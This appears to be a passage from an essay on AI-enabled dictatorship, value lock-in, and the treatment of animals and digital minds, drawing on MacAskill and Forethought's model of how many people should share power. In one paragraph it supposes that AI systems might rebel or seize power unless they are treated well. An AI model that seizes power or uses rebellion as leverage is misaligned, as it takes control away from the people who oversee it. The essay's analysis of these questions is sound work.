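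Rivalry can also harm voiceless beings. MacAskill considers giving AI systems a right to good treatment and to payment for their work, but notes that a country that did so would be at a disadvantage against countries that did not. A ruler without rivals could be more generous without falling behind, and could no longer use competition as an excuse for not doing so.

A regime could start with temporary control and keep extending it. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. If, for illustration, it had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, with each twice as long as the last, it would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting through the first five periods, or 310 years. If it instead faced a 5 per cent risk of losing power every ten years, its chance of lasting that long would be about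 20 per cent.

Rulers have tried to make their values permanent for thousands of years and almost all have failed, which is a reason to doubt that AI-backed rulers would succeed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. He expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The comparison shows that values need not keep changing just because they always have, but it gives no reason to think they will settle soon. The ruler's engineers would also have to give the AGI exactly the goals the ruler intended, since a faulty system could preserve the fault or turn on him.

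### Beings that cannot argue their own case

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's essay on moral convergence that much past moral progress came from wronged groups speaking up for themselves, which may not happen for many of the wrongs that future rulers could commit because the victims would have no voice. The argument also applies to people who never come to exist, since they cannot complain that nobody created them.

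British abolitionists and the Massachusetts voters who banned the sale of eggs from tightly caged hens show that people sometimes campaign for those who have no say in government. But these campaigners needed the freedom to organise and a government that could lose something by ignoring them. AI-backed rulers might allow campaigns for animals because they seem harmless, and still ignore them.

Even sincere moral beliefs may depend on earlier pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which ended polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If conviction often follows pressure, rulers who never feel pressure to treat animals better may never come to think they should.

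Digital minds could be easier to neglect than animals. A calf in pain struggles, and anyone who enters the barn can see it. The makers of a digital mind could train it to say it was content whatever it experienced, so asking it would reveal little. They could also make a mind that really enjoyed serving them. People disagree about whether that would be wrong. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter might see no victim, while someone who values freedom might see a slave who had been made unable to want anything else. A ruler who profited from such minds would have a reason to prefer the view that there was no victim.

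An AI-backed ruler might profit a great deal from not paying digital minds, because they could do most of the economy's work. Paying them would then be more like Britain's sacrifice of its sugar trade than like Denmark's cheap withdrawal from the slave trade. MacAskill argues that rulers would still have one selfish reason to pay them, because well-treated AI systems would have less incentive to try to seize power. The claim about costs therefore implies that rulers will treat AI systems better if those systems might rebel. Minds designed never to rebel would not have this protection, though they might suffer just as much.

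### Why a secure ruler might be kind

The hopeful view is that AI would free rulers to help voiceless beings by making the rulers secure. Past rulers were never safe. They had to pay supporters, watch for plots and prepare for wars, and anything they spent on prisoners or animals left less for these purposes. A ruler with obedient superintelligent machines would face few such dangers. He could tell the machines to make life better for everyone and choose among their proposals. If he were even slightly more kind than cruel, billions of beings would benefit.

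AI might also make such wrongs cheap to correct. Swiss voters rejected an end to factory farming after warnings of higher food prices. If AI helped to develop animal-free meat that cost less than chicken, a ruler could close factory farms without raising food prices.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a more general argument from wealth. People soon tire of spending more on themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help one more. An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a ruler who spends c on himself gets satisfaction of ln c, so each doubling adds the same amount, and each unit he spends on animals adds 0.001. Another unit spent on himself adds about 1/c. With a fortune of 500, he keeps everything, because even the last unit he spends on himself adds 0.002. Once he is spending 1,000 on himself, any further unit gives him more satisfaction if it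 goes to animals. With a fortune of 1,000,000, he gives them 999,000, although he cares about them no more than before.

The result depends on his wanting nothing else without limit. If he also enjoys building monuments to himself, and each unit spent on them always adds 0.002, he spends 500 on himself and the rest on monuments, so the animals get nothing, however rich he becomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want ever more galaxies, copies of themselves or shrines to their own image. They also note that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and give away about $50 billion. Most billionaires have not come to spend mainly on others, though they are poor compared with the rulers in the argument.

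AI advisers might change what the ruler wants. They could point out factual mistakes and contradictions in his moral views, and work through arguments that no human philosopher has had time to finish. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill said that companies could train AI to help people reflect on their values. He favoured giving it a general concern for others over having it promote one moral theory.

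A ruler can ignore such advice or never ask for it. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who suspects that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money for a partner's birthday present on strangers instead, but who buys the present anyway. Most people do not want to obey a wiser version of themselves whose conclusions seem alien to them.

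Dai doubts that the advice would be good. Developers train AI on large amounts of data and quick feedback, which mathematics and programming provide but philosophy does not. AI might therefore become much better at inventing weapons and influencing people than at working out what is right. Dai also points out that people using different systems could get different answers, so a ruler could keep the adviser that agreed with him. But Dai has also suggested that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because scientific progress may have to wait for experiments and philosophy does not.

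### Who takes power, and whom they answer to

The first of MacAskill's three reasons to expect bad results from a global dictator is that people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment, which no amount of wealth would prevent. Some people also enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and would want someone to remain powerless even if they had everything else.

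A coup that relied on AI might select for different people, since a technician who understood the technology might succeed with less intrigue and less appetite for violence than a general. It also seems fairer to compare a dictator with the ordinary people who would otherwise hold power than with an ideal ruler. Both points weaken MacAskill's argument, but the historical cases give it some support. Tsunayoshi, Joseph II and Leopold of Tuscany, who made some of the clearest attempts at kindness, all inherited their positions, and inheritance does not favour the ruthless as a coup does.

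MacAskill's second reason is that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views. A dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. One reply is that AI may ruin debate in free countries too, by being more persuasive than humans. In issue 462 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes experiments that support this worry. Researchers compared AI with elite human debaters. They then coached the debaters with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's mind and what the AI would have said instead. The debaters improved, but none did better than the AI.

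When the researchers limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed, its lead of 4.1 percentage points over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to have won mainly by producing more text. That is bad for debate, since the side with the most computing power could win without having the best case. But it also suggests remedies that a free country could try, such as limiting how much text an AI can send in a public discussion. In a dictatorship, only the dictator could decide whether to adopt them.

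A wise dictator might do better than a confused public, for instance by paying independent critics and using AI to test his own beliefs. But he would first have to want to discover his errors, and the rulers who most need critics are probably the least likely to hire them.

The third reason is that a dictator has nobody to trade with. In a moral trade, people who care about different things each give way on what matters less to them. Someone who cares a lot about animals could pay a shop to sell meat substitutes more cheaply, and both sides would gain. People with ordinary tastes might keep the Milky Way, while a small group with unusual moral aims got distant galaxies that few others wanted. A minority that cared about voiceless beings could achieve a lot this way, as long as it controlled something to trade.

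Some philosophers think that a lone ruler could still engage in acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate cooperate by predicting what each would do. This might even work better with one patient ruler than with many quarrelling ones. But the ruler would have to take an unusually abstract argument seriously, which makes this an unreliable protection for voiceless beings such as hens.

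### A model of shared power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model, which it credits to MacAskill, to estimate how many people should share power after an explosion of AI progress. Most powerholders in the model are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in or near the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe. A few are "bodhisattvas" (a Buddhist term for those who devote themselves to helping others), who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. A few others are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty or filling it with copies of themselves.

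The powerholders buy space resources at auction. Easygoers bid up the prices of nearby resources, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheaper ones further away. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, and both groups have the same average wealth, the world achieves B / (B + R) of the possible value. With no bodhisattvas, it achieves none.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that N powerholders include at least one of either is 1 − 0.9998^N. Since the two types are equally common, bodhisattvas get half the resources on average whenever either type is present. The expected share is therefore

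½ × (1 − 0.9998^N).

With a single dictator, the share is 0.01 per cent, the chance that he is a bodhisattva. The share grows almost in proportion to the number of powerholders until there are several thousand, then levels off at 50 per cent.

The model also includes "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe or a wasteful race into space. The last column of the table shows the results if one person in a million were a destroyer, a rate chosen here for illustration.

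| Number of powerholders | Expected share without destroyers (%) | Expected share with one destroyer per million people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 18 |

At first, each additional powerholder mainly raises the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva. Once there probably is one, another powerholder adds little except the risk of a destroyer. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, which makes about 10,000 powerholders the best number in this version of the model. But Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because the others could demand proof of good intentions before letting anyone leave the solar system.

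These numbers depend on guesses. Forethought estimates the frequency of bodhisattvas by multiplying the chances that someone is committed enough to doing good, reflects in the right way and starts from the right intuitions, which gives anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. The frequency of rivals matters just as much. If one person in ten were a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the expected share would never rise above about 0.1 per cent, however many people held power.

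A large group could still help in that case by jointly paying for something that each member values slightly. Suppose each powerholder gains 1 from every unit spent on their own private project and 0.001 from every unit that anyone spends on preventing animal suffering. A powerholder who alone moves one unit from the private project to the animals loses 1 and gains 0.001. If 10,000 powerholders agree to move one unit each, each loses 1 and gains 10. The agreement benefits every member if more than 1,000 take part. A dictator with the same values would spend nothing on the animals. This resembles the coalition whose members each care a little about the victims, except that here the benefit grows with the number of people who pay.

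Sharing power also improves reflection, because a dictator may see only people who depend on him, whereas equals can tell one another that they are wrong. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred, provided that they talk to one another and do not retreat to flattering AI companions.

Forethought's model puts the best number of powerholders at 10,000 to a million, but Forethought suspects the true figure is higher. The model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. It also treats powerholders as random picks from all living people. Ten officers who plan a coup together probably share most of their values, so they give far fewer than ten separate chances of finding a bodhisattva. For these reasons, Forethought worries more about coups by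 small groups than about rising wealth inequality, which would leave power with many more people.

The model is less informative about wrongs to voiceless beings than about missed opportunities. Its lowest score is zero, so a universe full of suffering counts as no worse than an empty one. Easygoers could keep factory farms throughout the Milky Way without reducing the score. The model also assumes that bodhisattvas can buy what they want, but an easygoer might refuse to sell the right to mistreat an animal or demand a very high price. The model supports sharing power among many people more clearly than it supports any particular number of people.

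### The option value argument under indifferent rulers

Sharing power also matters to the option value argument, which relies on later generations to make better decisions about the future. If one ruler could lock in his values, he or whoever he designed to succeed him would make those decisions instead.

*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor's objection that the argument relies on careful, modest altruists controlling the future. Such people would hardly need the option, because they would already have avoided most of the ways the future could go badly. Much of the suffering Gloor fears would come from events that become irreversible before such people are in charge. The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who adds that space settlers might be too far apart to coordinate a change of course, even if they wanted one.

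An average chance of correction can overstate how much wrongdoing would be corrected. Suppose that good and indifferent rulers are equally likely. Under good rulers the future contains 10 units of wrongdoing, and they correct 90 per cent of it. Under indifferent rulers it contains 100 units, and they correct 2 per cent. The average rate of correction is 46 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the expected wrongdoing is corrected (5.5 of 55 units), because most of it happens under indifferent rulers, who correct little of it.

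Gloor allows that option value may be worth something, because our descendants will know more about the world and may still have some risks left to reduce, even after long reflection. A commenter on the post is more pessimistic, arguing that reflective people might still endorse terrible things, such as harsh retribution or vast suffering for the sake of vast happiness. Human extinction might not settle the matter either. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. The choice would then pass to beings whose values nobody can predict.

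MacAskill suggests keeping options open by making important laws temporary, so that they lapse unless they are renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. An expiry date would be particularly useful for laws about digital minds, because it would force a review even if no victim could ask for one. But an autocrat could renew a bad law with a signature, as Egypt's rulers did with their state of emergency for three decades.

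The history of autocracies extends the critics' objection to more futures. Gloor and others worry most about malicious or indifferent rulers and about events that nobody controls. China's leaders, however, showed some concern for their people. They fed cities, reduced child mortality and restored medical insurance, and some of them were probably moved by what they saw in starving villages. But they acted late, and mostly when an error had begun to hurt the state. A future ruler could be as concerned about people as they were and still leave billions of animals or digital minds in misery. Option value may therefore be small even in futures that seem fairly good to the people living in them.

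The comparison with past autocrats is limited in several ways. None of them was as rich or secure as an AI-backed ruler might be, and some of their neglect may have come from fear and poverty. If kindness required no sacrifice from such a ruler, even weak sympathy could be enough, and there are few past cases that test this. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from one country and concerns people, who could at least speak. A future without autocrats would not necessarily be safe for voiceless beings either, since democracies built most of the early factory farms and could lock in their own values too.

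The comparison may also be too generous to future rulers. Past autocrats corrected errors partly because they needed workers, feared revolt or lost wars, and most of their reforms came when at least one of these was true. An AI-backed ruler might face none of these pressures. He could then have a worse record of correcting errors than they did, even if he were a somewhat better person.
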